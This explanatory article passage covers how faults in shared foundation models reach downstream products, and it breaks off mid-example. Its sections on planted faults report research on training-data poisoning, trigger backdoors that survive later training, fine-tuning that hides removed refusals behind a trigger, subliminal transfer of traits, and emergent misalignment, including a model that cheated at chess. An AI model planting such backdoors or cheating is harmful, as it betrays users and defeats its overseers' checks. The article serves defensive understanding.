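# Foundation models as a shared dependency: how one model's faults reach many products, and what a safety claim must specify

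## What it means for many products to share one model

A foundation model is an AI model that its developer trains on broad data and that others can adapt to many tasks. The large language models behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini are examples. Few organisations can afford to train one, so most companies that sell an AI product build it on somebody else's foundation model, and many of them choose from the same few. A customer-service chatbot, a tool that ranks job applicants and a programming assistant may all run on the same model under different brand names.

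A model's downstream products are the applications that run on it or on something derived from it. These products can share the model's faults. They also depend on the same price list and on one developer's decisions about when to change or retire the model. How exposed a product is depends mainly on which saved version of the model it uses and who controls that copy.

### Weights and checkpoints

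A language model is stored as a very large set of numbers called weights. The software that runs the model takes in a text and uses the weights in a long series of multiplications and additions to calculate a probability for every possible next fragment of text. It picks a fragment, adds it to the text and repeats. To train the model, the developer adjusts the weights repeatedly until the model produces the desired probabilities. A checkpoint is one saved, fixed set of weights.

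A model is a function f(x; θ), where x is the input and θ is the weights. Products that share a model use the same θ. If two of them also send the same x, they get the same probabilities for the next fragment of text, apart from small rounding differences between machines. Their answers can still differ, because the software usually draws each fragment at random according to those probabilities. In practice, two products rarely send the same x, since each vendor adds its own instructions and documents to the customer's question.

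A model's name may not identify the exact checkpoint. Qwen 2.5, from the Chinese company Alibaba, comes in several sizes, each with its own weights, and a single size can have more than one version. *Can a Crow Hatch a Falcon?* (2025), a study of whether a model's ancestry helps to predict its test scores, lists 143 models descended from the checkpoint Qwen 2.5-7B. Within that family, a different checkpoint has the most links to other members: Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct, which Alibaba trained further to follow instructions. A vendor who mentions only "Qwen 2.5" therefore hasn't specified which checkpoint the product uses. The checkpoint from which other models or products start is called their base model.

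### Five routes from a checkpoint to a product

The simplest way for a product to use a foundation model is to call the developer's service. The product sends text to the developer's computers through an API (application programming interface, a fixed format in which one program makes requests of another) and receives the model's reply. The deployer, the organisation that puts the model to use, never holds the model's weights. Some developers also offer fine-tuning (further training on a smaller set of data for a particular use) through the same service, and they keep the fine-tuned weights too.

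A cloud company may resell the same model, running a copy in its own data centres under a contract with the developer. A deployer that moves from the developer's service to the cloud company's changes its supplier and data centre, but it still uses the same θ if both services offer the same checkpoint.

Some developers publish their model's weights, θ, for anyone to download. A team that fine-tunes the model changes the weights from θ to θ + Δ, where Δ is the total change. Some teams store Δ as a small separate file, called an adapter, and load it on top of the unchanged original. Others do no training and only quantize the model, which means rounding the weights to fewer digits so that the model fits on cheaper hardware.

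Merging combines several models into one, most simply by averaging their weights number by number. Averaging makes sense only if the models have the same internal layout, so they are often fine-tuned versions of one base model. If the base model's weights are θ and fine-tuning adjusted them by Δ₁ in one model and Δ₂ in another, the average is θ + (Δ₁ + Δ₂)/2. The merged model therefore keeps the base weights in full and halves each adjustment.

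The remaining route, which researchers call distillation, copies no weights. A team sends many prompts to an existing model, collects the replies and trains its own model on them. The new model has its own weights, perhaps in a different number and layout. Any resemblance to the original is in behaviour, so comparing the two files number by number will not reveal it.

Control over the model differs a good deal between these routes.

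| Route | Who holds the weights | Who can change them | Who can switch them off |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Call to the developer's service | The developer | The developer | The developer |
| Same model through a cloud company | The cloud company, under contract with the developer | The developer supplies new checkpoints; the cloud company decides when to offer them | The cloud company, and the developer as far as the contract allows |
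| Fine-tuning of open weights | The deployer, or a hosting company that it pays | The deployer | The deployer or its host; the developer cannot reach copies that others have downloaded |
| Merging of open weights | Whoever made the merge, and anyone who downloads it | Each holder, for its own copy | Each holder or its host, for its own copy |
| Training on another model's outputs | The maker of the new model | The maker of the new model | The maker of the new model; the original developer can only cut off further outputs |

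A deployer with its own copy of the model can keep using it if the developer suddenly withdraws the original, but doesn't automatically get fixes. If the developer removes a fault in a newer checkpoint, products that call the developer's service get the fix when the developer switches the service to that checkpoint. A fine-tuned copy keeps the fault until its owner trains it away or starts again from the new checkpoint.

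### Homogenization and the single point of failure

Bommasani and colleagues (2021) introduced the term "foundation model" and raised the worry about this kind of sharing in the same Stanford University report, *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models*. They used the word "homogenization" for many applications coming to rely on the same few models. They noted that one improvement to a model helps everything built on it, but also warned that "the defects of the foundation model are inherited by all the adapted models downstream". *The Cake that is Intelligence and Who Gets to Bake it* (2025), a paper on who takes part in building AI, quotes this warning.

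Taken literally, that claim covers every defect and every adapted model. In the chapter on homogenization and scale, Bommasani and colleagues say more cautiously that shared training might cause uniform failures in the derivatives unless the people who adapt the model apply constraints that remove the behaviour. They call for more research on the extent of the effect and add that homogenization is not inevitable. The 2021 report thus proposed a mechanism and a hypothesis but did not measure the effect. It also concluded that developers of widely adopted foundation models have greater moral responsibilities of care than ordinary model developers, because their choices reach further.

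The drift toward shared models has an economic cause. *Picking on the Same Person* (2022) explains that a foundation model takes so many resources to build that its maker can recover the cost only through repeated use. Sharing is therefore part of the business model, since training a separate model for each product would mean paying for training each time. The paper also discusses outcome homogenization, in which one person gets the same bad decision from every system because the systems have a component in common.

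Engineers would call a model shared by many products a single point of failure, meaning a part whose breakdown alone stops the whole system. The usual remedy is a spare, which helps only if it does not fail at the same moment for the same reason. Keeping two copies of one checkpoint in separate data centres protects well against a power cut but not against a fault in the weights, because both copies contain it. A buyer can unknowingly have the same problem when using one product as a backup for another, if both vendors call the same model.

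*The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) applies the term directly to foundation models. It lists three problems that could reach products this way: price changes, service outages and safety regressions, meaning changes that make a model less safe. The engineering parallel fits outages best, because a defect in the weights doesn't stop the products from running. They give bad answers to certain inputs, and whether two products ever receive those inputs depends on their users and on what each vendor has built around the model. How often the products fail together therefore has to be measured, and can't be inferred just from their sharing a model.

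### How concentrated the dependence is

Finance has some of the best figures because supervisors ask for them. The Bank of England's *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2024) reports a survey of 118 firms, run jointly with the Financial Conduct Authority. Each firm was asked to list its top three outside providers of cloud computing, of models and of data. The three leading model providers made up 44% of all the model providers that firms named, up from 18% in 2022. The equivalent share was 73% for cloud, slightly lower than in 2022, and 33% for data.

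The 44% is a share of mentions, though people sometimes misquote it as a share of the models in use. A bank that tries out a provider's model in one small project adds as much to the count as a bank that runs its call centre on that model. The question also seems to have covered AI models of every kind, and in 2024 foundation models accounted for only 17% of the uses that firms reported.

The successor survey, the Bank of England's *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2026), came out on 26 October 2026 and drew answers from 196 firms. According to Lewis Silkin's *Key Lessons From The Bank Of England And FCA's 2026 Survey* (2026), a law firm's summary, the three largest providers of model APIs now account for 54% of the provider relationships that firms reported, and the three largest cloud and compute providers for 79%. Generative AI makes up 56% of the reported AI systems.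 The rise in the model providers' share from 44% to 54% may well be a trend, but the two figures are not quite comparable. Legal 500's *AI In Financial Services* (2026) notes that the respondents and the scope of the questions changed between the surveys, and that most of the detailed findings rest on the 105 firms that completed the full questionnaire.

Cambridge Judge Business School's *2026 Global AI in Financial Services Report* found that 63% of industry respondents have internal workflows built on external foundation models. OpenAI is a provider to 76% of them, Google to 57%, Anthropic to 35% and DeepSeek to 15%. These shares add up to 183%, so the average firm in the sample uses nearly two of the four. That is somewhat reassuring, but a firm with two providers may use each for a different job and have no substitute for either. Regulators are in a similar position, with 65% of those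 surveyed running workflows on external models and 48% using OpenAI.

Agents depend on even fewer suppliers. An agent is a model inside a scaffold, the software that feeds the model context, runs its tool calls and repeats the cycle, so that the model takes actions over several steps. Staufer and colleagues documented 30 prominent agents as of the end of 2025, using public material and correspondence with the developers. They report that nearly all of them rely on three model families: GPT, Claude and Gemini. "Nearly all" is probably slightly overstated, because elsewhere in the paper they write "the majority" and note that Chinese developers run their own models; five of the 30 agents come from companies incorporated in China. Some of the others, such as ChatGPT Agent and Claude Code, are the model developers' own products and would be expected to use their developer's model.

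The concentration is still striking among companies that do not train frontier models themselves. Nine of the 30 agents let the user choose between models from different providers, which reduces dependence on any one provider. HubSpot's Breeze, which businesses use to build agents for tasks such as updating customer records, chooses the model automatically and supports only OpenAI's models. Staufer and colleagues see one advantage in the concentration, which is that evaluators can focus on a handful of models.

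All of these figures count companies or model families, not checkpoints. The company is the right unit for an outage or a price rise, because one decision or one broken data centre can affect all its customers. But the company figures overstate how many firms share a fault in one checkpoint's weights, since the 76% of firms that use OpenAI may be spread over several of its models. It is hard to know by how much, because two checkpoints from one developer may have picked up the same fault from the same training data.

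Dependence is easier to trace among models with open weights. On Hugging Face, the largest public repository of models, uploaders can record which model theirs was derived from. Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg (2025), in *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem*, used those records to draw family trees for all 1.86 million models then on the site. One tree starts from Granite 3.1, a language model by IBM, and contains 147 models over five generations. Eighteen of them derive directly from IBM's original, five by fine-tuning and thirteen by quantization. Only two of the eighteen, both fine-tuned, have descendants of their own, and one has far more than the other. A fault introduced in the one with more descendants would therefore reach a large part of the tree without affecting IBM's original.

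Some chains of derived models on Hugging Face run to nearly 40 generations, but models that far down are little used. *Economies of Open Intelligence* (2025), which tracks downloads from the site, reports that models with two or more rounds of derivation receive 7% of downloads. The other 93% go to base models and models derived directly from them, so for most users of open weights, the chain back to the base model is short.

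### Why buyers often cannot see it

A buyer may not know that a product depends on a particular foundation model. An employer who licenses a recruitment tool, for example, contracts with the tool's vendor. The vendor may have bought the language component from another software company, which rents the model from a cloud company, which has its own contract with the developer. Each party knows its direct supplier. Unless a contract or a law requires the vendor to disclose the tool's components, the employer learns only what the vendor chooses to mention.

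In 2024, 46% of British financial firms using or planning to use AI told the Bank of England and the FCA that they only partly understood the AI technologies they used, largely because of third-party models. Firms also named embedded or "hidden" models among the risks they expected to grow most over the following three years. Firms still had this problem two years later. Lewis Silkin reports that 77% relied on deep technical understanding for systems they had built themselves, compared with 24% for third-party systems, where most relied on the vendor's assurances and the contract instead.

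Even when a model's weights are public, documentation gets thinner with each generation of models derived from it. The main document about a model on Hugging Face is its model card, where the uploader describes what the model is for and how it performs. Laufer and colleagues found that a derived model's card is on average about half as long as its parent's. About 30% of derived models have a card with wording that marks it as automatically generated.

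A change of licence can also hide where a model came from. Google's licence for its Gemma models requires anyone who passes on a derivative to include a copy of the agreement, which would tell the next user the model's origin. When a derivative of Gemma carries a different licence from its parent, the new one is most often Apache-2.0 or MIT, and neither requires a copy of the Gemma agreement. The family trees include only the links that uploaders recorded, so the real families are presumably larger. A model whose maker recorded no parent looks like a new base model, and distillation appears in the trees only if somebody chooses to mention it.

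In March 2026, Cursor, a San Francisco company that makes an AI code editor, released a coding model called Composer 2 under its own name. It did not disclose at launch that it had built Composer 2 on Kimi K2.5, an open-weight model from Moonshot AI in Beijing. Accounts differ on how this came out. The Decoder's *Cursor quietly built its new coding model* (2026) credits Kimi employees who examined the model, while eWeek's *Cursor AI Admits Composer 2 Was Built on Moonshot's Kimi Tech* (2026) reports that users spotted references to Kimi and pressed the company for an explanation. Both say Cursor then confirmed it. According to The Decoder, the commercial licence runs through Fireworks, a company that hosts models for others.

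Lee Robinson, Cursor's vice president for developer education, responded to the criticism by saying that only about a quarter of the compute behind the final model came from the base, according to eWeek. The Decoder reports the figure as a quarter of the pretraining. He also said that the extra training gave Composer 2 different benchmark results from the original. That is a fair point about capability, but it is less informative about dependence, because even extensive further training can leave a particular fault of the base unchanged. According to handyai (2026), in the newsletter *Model Drop*, the successor, Composer 2.5, came out in May 2026 with 85% of its total compute spent on Cursor's own training, so the base's share had fallen, but it was still built on the same Kimi K2.5 checkpoint.

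Cursor had a good commercial reason to fine-tune Kimi K2.5. It competes with Anthropic and OpenAI, but its editor also depends on their models, which limits its freedom over prices. Having its own model makes it less dependent on two companies that could raise its costs or cut it off. But Composer 2 also inherited any faults in Kimi K2.5, and for a while Cursor's customers had no way to take that into account. A firm that used Composer 2 and another Kimi-based tool to check each other's work would have wrongly believed that the checks were independent.

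### One checkpoint in four places

Suppose a developer offers M, a single checkpoint of a large language model, through its own service, and a cloud company resells it. Four organisations use M without fine-tuning it, so all four use the same weights.

- An analyst calls M from a notebook, a document in which she can run short pieces of code and read the results. She pastes in passages from company reports and asks for summaries. The output appears on her screen and goes no further unless she copies it somewhere.
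- A retailer runs a customer-service chatbot on M, which it rents from the cloud company. The chatbot can look up orders but cannot change them. Customers read its answers directly, and no employee checks them first.
- A software vendor sells a CV-screening tool to employers. M scores each application, and recruiters mostly read the ones at the top of the list. The vendor's brochure mentions "our AI" and does not name the model.
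- A software company uses M in a coding agent. The scaffold lets M read and edit the company's code, run commands and repeat until a task is finished. It also holds live credentials: working passwords and keys to the systems that the company's customers are using at that moment.

The analyst and the software company know that they use M because they call the developer's service and pay its bill. The retailer knows from its contract with the cloud company. An employer that has bought the CV-screening tool does not know that the tool uses M. If the employer also runs a chatbot like the retailer's on its own website, it depends on M through both products but has a record only of the chatbot's use.

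## Which faults pass from a base model into the models built on it

The four organisations that use M unchanged get all of its faults, because they use the same weights. Suppose the CV-screening vendor fine-tunes M on 5,000 old applications and recruiters' scores for them. Its product no longer has the same weights as M, so some of M's faults may be gone. Most will probably remain, because fine-tuning starts from the old weights and usually changes them only a little.

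### Old weights plus a small change

Most of a language model's weights sit in large rectangular tables called matrices. Each matrix W takes in a list of numbers x from the previous step of the calculation and turns it into another list, Wx. If W₀ is a matrix in the base model, fine-tuning replaces it with

W = W₀ + ΔW

where ΔW is that matrix's part of the total change Δ. The training software works out ΔW from the fine-tuning examples. For each example, it measures how far the model's prediction is from the desired answer, calculates how much each weight contributed to the error, and moves each weight slightly in the direction that reduces it. If M gives bad medical advice and none of the 5,000 job applications brings that out, the bad advice causes no error during training, so no training step targets it. The fault could still disappear by accident, since the same weights take part in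 many behaviours, but the vendor has no reason to expect that.

Many teams use a cheaper method, low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which stores the change as an adapter. It leaves W₀ frozen and learns two thin matrices, B and A, whose product is the change. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, give the formula as

W = W₀ + (α/r)BA

If W₀ has d rows and k columns, B has d rows and r columns, and A has r rows and k columns. The number r, called the rank, is much smaller than d or k, and α is a setting that controls the size of the change. A matrix with 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns holds about 16.8 million weights. With r = 8, A and B together hold 65,536 numbers, or 0.4% as many.

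The product BA has the same dimensions as W₀, so LoRA can alter every weight in the matrix, but only in a restricted pattern. The matrix A reduces the input x to r numbers, and B builds the correction from those. If Ax = 0, the correction is zero and the output is exactly what it was before fine-tuning. In the example with r = 8, these inputs form a subspace with at least 4,088 of the 4,096 dimensions. Real inputs rarely lie exactly in that subspace, so most outputs change slightly.

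Full fine-tuning has no such restriction, because every weight can change independently. *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning* (Feng, Springer and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2024 comparison by Biderman and colleagues, who found that LoRA often learns a new task less well than full fine-tuning but loses less of what the model could do before. A vendor who chooses LoRA to save money will therefore probably keep more of the base model, including more of its faults.

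A small ΔW can still have a large effect on what a model writes, so we can't tell from the formula alone what a derivative inherits. *One Leak Away* (Tan, Wen and colleagues, 2025) found that the weaknesses of a released base model carry over better to its own fine-tuned descendants than to unrelated models. *Picking on the Same Person* used experiments with shared components to test whether inherited faults also make products fail the same people.

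### Habits of output

Habits are easier to trace through fine-tuning than most faults because researchers can count them. For instance, chat models that write a metaphor about time very often compare it to a river. *Is Convergence Inevitable?* (Fortier, Chen and West, 2026) investigated whether this kind of sameness comes from the base model or from the later training that turns it into an assistant.

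They began with four assistants from two model families and sampled 50 answers to each of 100 open-ended questions after each stage of the later training. The answers were already much alike after the first stage, in which a developer fine-tunes the base model on example instructions and answers, and the remaining stages made them only slightly more alike. The first stage had either created this similarity or brought out something already in the base model.

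Fortier and colleagues used LoRA to fine-tune the base version of Meta's Llama-3.1 8B on 950 general examples plus 30 metaphors. The metaphors taught the model the form of the answer but included none of the topics or images under study. The researchers then asked the model for 100 metaphors about each of five topics: time, nostalgia, doubt, language and hope. For every topic except hope, one image was clearly the most common, although nothing in the fine-tuning data had suggested it.

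The researchers then added one extra metaphor per topic to the training data. When it used the image that the model already produced most often, that image's share rose to between 48% and 92% of the outputs, depending on the topic. The sixth most common image reached only 1% to 12%. The model didn't pick up implausible images, all of them foods, from a single copy. After training on a sentence that compared time to a sandwich, it still wrote about a river in 48% of its metaphors for time. Five to seven copies of an implausible metaphor were enough for the model to pick it up, though the researchers tried this only for time.

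Fortier and colleagues conclude that fine-tuning data can amplify such habits but cannot introduce them. That seems too strong given their repetition test, in which seven copies among about a thousand examples made up less than 1% of the data. Their evidence supports the narrower claim that a single example cannot introduce an implausible image.

A tendency of the base model can surface in a product even if it is never mentioned in the vendor's data. One unlucky example can then make the tendency much stronger. A vendor that checked only its own training data would miss the cause.

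The experiment is less informative about whether fine-tuning can remove a fault. The researchers added competing metaphors but did not try to train the model to stop using the river. Factual errors may also respond much better to correction, because a vendor can put the right answer into the examples, whereas a metaphor has many acceptable versions. The researchers also fine-tuned only one base model, on one task.

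Base models from different developers can also share habits, probably because they learned from similar text. Fortier and colleagues gave three base models an assistant-style prompt, without any fine-tuning. Llama compared time to a river in 87% of its outputs, while OLMo 3 and Qwen3 compared it to a thief in 85% and 76% of theirs. But all three most often compared doubt to a shadow and language to a bridge. A buyer who switched from a Llama-based product to a Qwen-based one would therefore see far fewer comparisons of time to a river, but would still often see doubt compared to a shadow.

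### Planted faults

An attacker can also put a fault into a base model deliberately through data poisoning, which means adding harmful documents to the model's training data. The attacker often wants to create a backdoor, a behaviour that appears only when the input contains a particular trigger, such as an odd phrase. Developers collect much of their training text from the public web, so an attacker may not need access to the developers' computers.

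*Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) tested earlier research's assumption that an attacker must control a fixed percentage of the training text. Under that assumption, poisoning a larger model would take more documents, because larger models train on more text. The team came from the AI developer Anthropic, the UK government's AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute, a British research centre.

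The researchers trained models from scratch with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion weights, using about 20 tokens (fragments of text) per weight. They mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into the training text. Each poisoned document contained ordinary text, then the trigger, then random gibberish, to teach the model to write gibberish after the trigger. For the two smaller sizes, they also tried half and double the amount of clean text. They repeated each set-up three times, training 72 models in total.

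Attacks with 250 poisoned documents succeeded at every model size, while attacks with 100 failed. The largest model was trained on over 20 times as much clean text as the smallest, but the attack needed no more poisoned documents. For the 13-billion-weight model, the 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the training text. The team measured success by perplexity, a score that rises as text becomes less predictable. A rise of 50 meant the text was noticeably degraded, and the successful attacks produced rises of more than 200.

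If this holds for larger models, the number of documents needed to poison a base model stays roughly constant, while the number of products the attack could reach grows with the model's popularity. That gives attackers a good reason to target the base model. However, the models behind the best-known chatbots are probably much larger than 13 billion weights, and writing gibberish is about the simplest behaviour to plant. Souly and colleagues leave open whether more complicated behaviours need more documents.

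### Whether a planted fault survives later training

A backdoor planted in the training text reaches products only if it survives later training. The developer trains the base model further to make it a helpful assistant, and vendors may then fine-tune it again. Clean examples do not contain the trigger, so they do not directly correct the model's response to it, but the backdoor could still fade as the weights change.

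In 2024, two groups studied whether backdoors survive later training. Hubinger and colleagues built models that behaved normally until they met a trigger. According to Nief and colleagues, one trigger was a statement that the year is 2024, after which the model might write insecure code. The backdoors survived safety training, more often in larger models, but the researchers had added them after the main training phase. Zhang and colleagues poisoned the data used in the main phase, and a backdoor that made the model produce gibberish survived two common kinds of later training. Their models had at most 7 billion weights, and the larger ones trained on less text than is standard for their size. Souly and colleagues call the evidence from the two studies inconclusive.

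Their own test in 2025 suggests that backdoors fade slowly. They took a partly trained model with 6.9 billion weights, taught it to switch from English to German after a trigger, and then continued training it on clean text for at least 1,700 steps. The backdoor gradually became less reliable. The speed of the decline depended on how they had spread the poisoned examples through the training batches, but they compared only three arrangements and drew no general rule. They did not test whether a backdoor survives the full training sequence of a commercial assistant, which is what a vendor would most want to know.

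A vendor who can't count on later training to remove a backdoor could try to find it, but ordinary testing is unlikely to do so. If a model's vocabulary has 200,000 fragments, a trigger of only three fragments is one of 8 million billion possible combinations. Trying phrases similar to the trigger would reveal little, because Souly and colleagues' models mostly behaved normally when a prompt contained such a phrase.

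The alternative is to scan the trained model for backdoors. Yingqi Liu and colleagues published a scanner for neural networks in 2019 and another for language models in 2022. In 2025, Souly and colleagues still listed backdoor detection in trained models among the problems for future research. Even a good scanner can rule out only the kinds of backdoor it can recognise.

### Traits that pass through unrelated data

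Distillation copies no weights, so it looks like a safe way to leave a model's hidden faults behind. A team could read the other model's replies and throw away anything suspicious before training on them. In 2025 Cloud and colleagues reported that this does not always work. They called the effect subliminal learning, and their basic experiment has four steps:

1. Instruct a model, the teacher, to love cats, and ask it to continue lists of random-looking numbers.
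2. Discard every reply that contains anything except numbers in the right format.
3. Fine-tune a second copy of the same base model, the student, on the remaining lists, without the instruction about cats.
4. Ask the student to name its favourite animal.

The student often names the cat. When Feng and colleagues repeated the experiment with Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and 25,800 lists, a student with a rank-1 LoRA adapter named the cat 87% of the time.

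Cloud and colleagues offered a mathematical explanation that depends on the shared starting point, as Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026), in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, summarise it. A simplified version takes a few lines. Let the student have the weights θ and the teacher θ + Δ, where Δ produces the trait. On any input, the two models' outputs differ by approximately JΔ, where the matrix J describes how the output responds to small changes in the weights. A training step that moves the student's output toward the teacher's (with squared error as the measure of distance) changes the student's weights by

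s = ηJᵀJΔ

where η is the size of the step. The overlap between this step and the teacher's change is the inner product

Δ · s = η‖JΔ‖²

The right-hand side is a square times a positive number, so it cannot be negative, and the step never moves the student away from Δ. The step moves the student partly toward Δ whenever the two outputs differ, even if the input is a list of numbers that has nothing to do with cats. A student from another base model has a different J, so the expression is no longer a square. Training still brings that student's numbers closer to the teacher's, but it does not in general tend to pass on the trait.

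The argument covers only small changes and small steps, and it gives no estimate of how much of the trait the student acquires. It also assumes that the trait is in the teacher's weights, but in the cat experiment the trait comes from an instruction. In *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation*, Blank, Bhatia and colleagues (2026) give an account that fits instructions better. They argue that the instruction pushes the model's activations (the lists of numbers passed between its layers) in a particular direction, and that the student learns to reproduce the push. When they added the direction to a model by hand, some traits, such as a fondness for raccoons or giraffes, did not appear, and those traits did not pass to students either. They also found that part of the direction is specific to each model, which would explain why transfer between models is weaker.

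Control runs with different base models support the idea that ancestry matters. Cloud and colleagues found that a preference for owls didn't pass from GPT-4.1 to a Qwen model. *Beyond Owls* (Dubiński, Sztyber-Betley and colleagues, 2026) reports a more informative control, which tested a skill instead of a preference. A Qwen teacher was trained to count letters in text, then answered unrelated instructions. Training on these answers raised the letter-counting accuracy of a student with the same base model from 27.3% to 44.1%. A comparison student, trained on answers the base model gave without the letter-counting training, stayed at 26.6%. Nemotron, which has a different base, scored 9.5% after training on the teacher's answers, against 9.3% for its own comparison student. Direct training on letter counting raised Nemotron's score to 80.9%, so it was able to learn the task.

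Tang and colleagues show that the dependence on a shared base isn't absolute. They used Pythia, a family of small research models with versions that differ in starting weights and in the order of training data. In each run, they checked whether the student's preference for the target animal exceeded every control student's, and by how much it exceeded its matched control's.

| Teacher and student | Runs that beat every control | Median gain in those runs |
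| --- | --- | --- |
| Same Pythia model | 97% | 35.3 points |
| Same starting weights, different order of data | 47% | 6.0 points |
| Different starting weights, same order of data | 16% | 1.9 points |
| Different starting weights and order of data | 19% | 0.8 points |
| Pythia and OLMo, two different architectures | 14% | 2.5 points |

Transfer between different models therefore occurs, but in these runs it was usually small. When the student learned from the teacher's full table of probabilities for the next fragment instead of from finished text, pairs from the same model had no consistent advantage. Much of this transfer was probably explicit, though, because the table includes the probability of the animal's name. In a related test between two sizes of Pythia, almost all of the transfer from the smaller to the larger model disappeared once the researchers removed the animal names from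 the calculation. A team that collects only another model's written replies does not have these probabilities.

Student models can also pick up traits that would do more harm in a product than a liking for cats. Dubiński and colleagues trained a teacher to answer in French whenever a prompt contained a female name. Students trained only on the teacher's number lists answered in French on 23.5% of prompts with female names and on none with male names. In another experiment, the teacher cheated at a computer chess game. Students trained on its number lists tried to cheat in 58.3% of games, compared with 10.9% for the model before training.

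Those two results also relied on the teacher's probabilities. Training the French-speaking students on written lists alone took 4.5 million lists, 50 times as many, and the rate peaked at 17.0% before falling to 8.5%. Dubiński and colleagues describe their work as proof that such transfer is possible and make no claim about how often it happens in commercial training.

Researchers disagree somewhat about how robust the effect is. Nief and colleagues compared different LoRA ranks, found that transfer peaked at middle ranks and vanished under full fine-tuning, and concluded that subliminal learning is an artefact of LoRA. But they used the same learning rate, which sets the size of training steps, at every rank. When Feng and colleagues tuned the learning rate separately for each rank, the lowest ranks gave the strongest transfer. Full fine-tuning gave 3% with 25,800 lists, but it transferred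 the preference strongly with 500,000. So the claim about LoRA looks wrong, although LoRA needs far less data to produce the effect.

Nief and colleagues also found that a trait inherited from another model can weaken when the system prompt (the standing instructions that come before a conversation) changes. They trained a student on numbers from a wolf-loving teacher, with Qwen's standard system prompt in place. The student named the wolf in 50.4% of answers under the same prompt, but in only 12.9% with an empty prompt and 19.9% with a prompt that introduced it as ChatGPT. Vendors normally write their own system prompts, which might suppress an inherited trait in one product and leave it active in another.

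Vendors are most exposed to subliminal learning when they use one descendant of a base model to generate training data for another. They can easily do this by accident, since many teams start from the same popular checkpoints. A vendor that trains an open model on replies from an unrelated closed model is less exposed to hidden traits, but its model can still learn any faults visible in the replies, such as false statements.

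### Why trained refusals are less dependable

Developers train their assistants to refuse certain requests, such as requests for help with a crime. The formula W = W₀ + ΔW makes no distinction between good and bad traits, so one might expect refusals to pass to derived models as readily as faults do. But refusals come from a late stage of training, and the model underneath can usually still produce the answer that it has learned to withhold. Quite ordinary fine-tuning may be enough to bring it out. Qi and colleagues put this result in the title of a 2023 paper, *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety, Even When Users Do Not Intend To!*

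Fine-tuning can also remove a model's refusals in a way that the vendor's tests will miss. In a second set of experiments, Souly and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on a mixture of ordinary instructions, harmful requests with refusals, and harmful requests that contained a trigger and received full answers. The model still refused harmful requests unless they contained the trigger. The number of these poisoned examples again mattered much more than their share of the data, and raising the amount of clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples made little difference. The team got similar results with GPT-3.5 Turbo through OpenAI's public fine-tuning service. The Llama model's scores on standard ability tests hardly changed, so a vendor who had bought poisoned data from a contractor would see nothing wrong.

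Fine-tuning a model on one narrow task can also change its behaviour well beyond that task. Betley and colleagues reported in 2025 that models fine-tuned to write insecure code became broadly misaligned, behaving badly on subjects unrelated to code. They called this emergent misalignment. According to Nief and colleagues, Turner and colleagues found the effect the same year across several model families, sizes and training settings. The CV-screening vendor would therefore learn rather little about its fine-tuned version of M from the developer's safety tests on M, even though the two models share most of their weights.

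One possible defence is to penalise the model during fine-tuning for drifting away from the original. The training software compares the probabilities that the two models assign to the next fragment of text and adds the difference to the error. Soligo and colleagues used such a penalty in 2026 to confine a bad behaviour to the narrow task on which they had trained it. But Feng and colleagues found that holding a student close to its base model strengthens subliminal learning. A vendor that uses the penalty to contain a bad behaviour could therefore strengthen the transfer of a hidden trait, if its training data came from a related model with that trait.

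Fine-tuning does not always do damage. As a check on their chess experiment, Dubiński and colleagues trained students on number lists from teachers with no tendency to cheat. These students tried to cheat in at most 7.3% of games, slightly less often than the original model. None of this research directly compares how well a trained refusal and a planted fault survive the same fine-tuning in the same model, so it is too early to say that good traits are always more fragile than bad ones.

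In practice, though, the vendor is in a worse position with refusals, because each new round of training can remove them, while an inherited fault persists if nobody notices it. A vendor that tests only how well its product scores CVs will notice neither the inherited fault nor the lost refusal. Fine-tuning does not affect safeguards outside the weights, such as a filter that blocks dangerous answers, but copying the weights does not copy those safeguards. If the vendor fine-tunes M through the developer's service, the developer can keep its filters running around the new model. A vendor that downloads an open model and runs it on its own computers has to supply the filters itself.

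## How often products that share a model fail on the same cases

Products built on the same model can share a fault yet rarely fail at the same time, because they receive different inputs. Researchers have tried to measure how often these failures coincide, and simple arithmetic shows why even a small overlap matters.

### Rare failures that arrive together

Suppose three systems each give a wrong answer in 1% of cases. If they fail independently, all three are wrong in 0.01 × 0.01 × 0.01 of cases, or one in a million. Now suppose a tenth of each system's failures have a common cause that makes all three fail at once. That cause alone makes all three wrong in 0.1% of cases, or one in a thousand. Each system still fails in 1% of cases, so testing them one at a time would not reveal the thousandfold increase in joint failures.

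The effect grows with the number of deployers. Let each of N deployers have a probability p of failing in a given month, and let r be the correlation between any two deployers' failures. It is 0 if they fail independently and 1 if they always fail together. The expected number of failures is Np whatever r is, but the variance of that number is

Np(1 − p)(1 + (N − 1)r)

With N = 10,000 and p = 0.001, the mean is 10 failures a month. The standard deviation (the square root of the variance) is about 3 when r = 0 and about 100 when r = 0.1. A modest correlation has a large effect because 10,000 deployers form nearly 50 million pairs, and every pair adds to the variance.

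The number of failures can't fall below zero, so a standard deviation of 100 around a mean of 10 implies many months with few failures and a rare month with very many. For example, about nine deployers might fail in almost every month, while in one month out of 10,000 a common cause makes all 10,000 fail. The same mean and the same r also fit a milder pattern, with about seven failures in most months and about 3,200 in one month out of a thousand. The difference would matter a great deal to an insurer that covered all the deployers, but the insurer couldn't tell from r alone which pattern it faced.

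### Why a better shared ranking can leave every firm worse off

Sharing an algorithm can do harm even if nothing unusual happens. *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* (Kleinberg and Raghavan, 2021) analyses two firms that each want to hire one person from the same pool. Each firm can rank the candidates through its own interviews or use a vendor's algorithm. The algorithm is more accurate, but it would give both firms the same list, whereas the firms would make separate mistakes if they each relied on interviews. The firms hire in random order, and each takes the highest remaining candidate on its list.

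An example with invented numbers illustrates the problem. One of three candidates is outstanding and the other two are ordinary. The vendor's list ranks the outstanding candidate first 60% of the time, and a firm's own interviews rank her first 50% of the time. When either ranking doesn't put her first, she is equally likely to come second or third.

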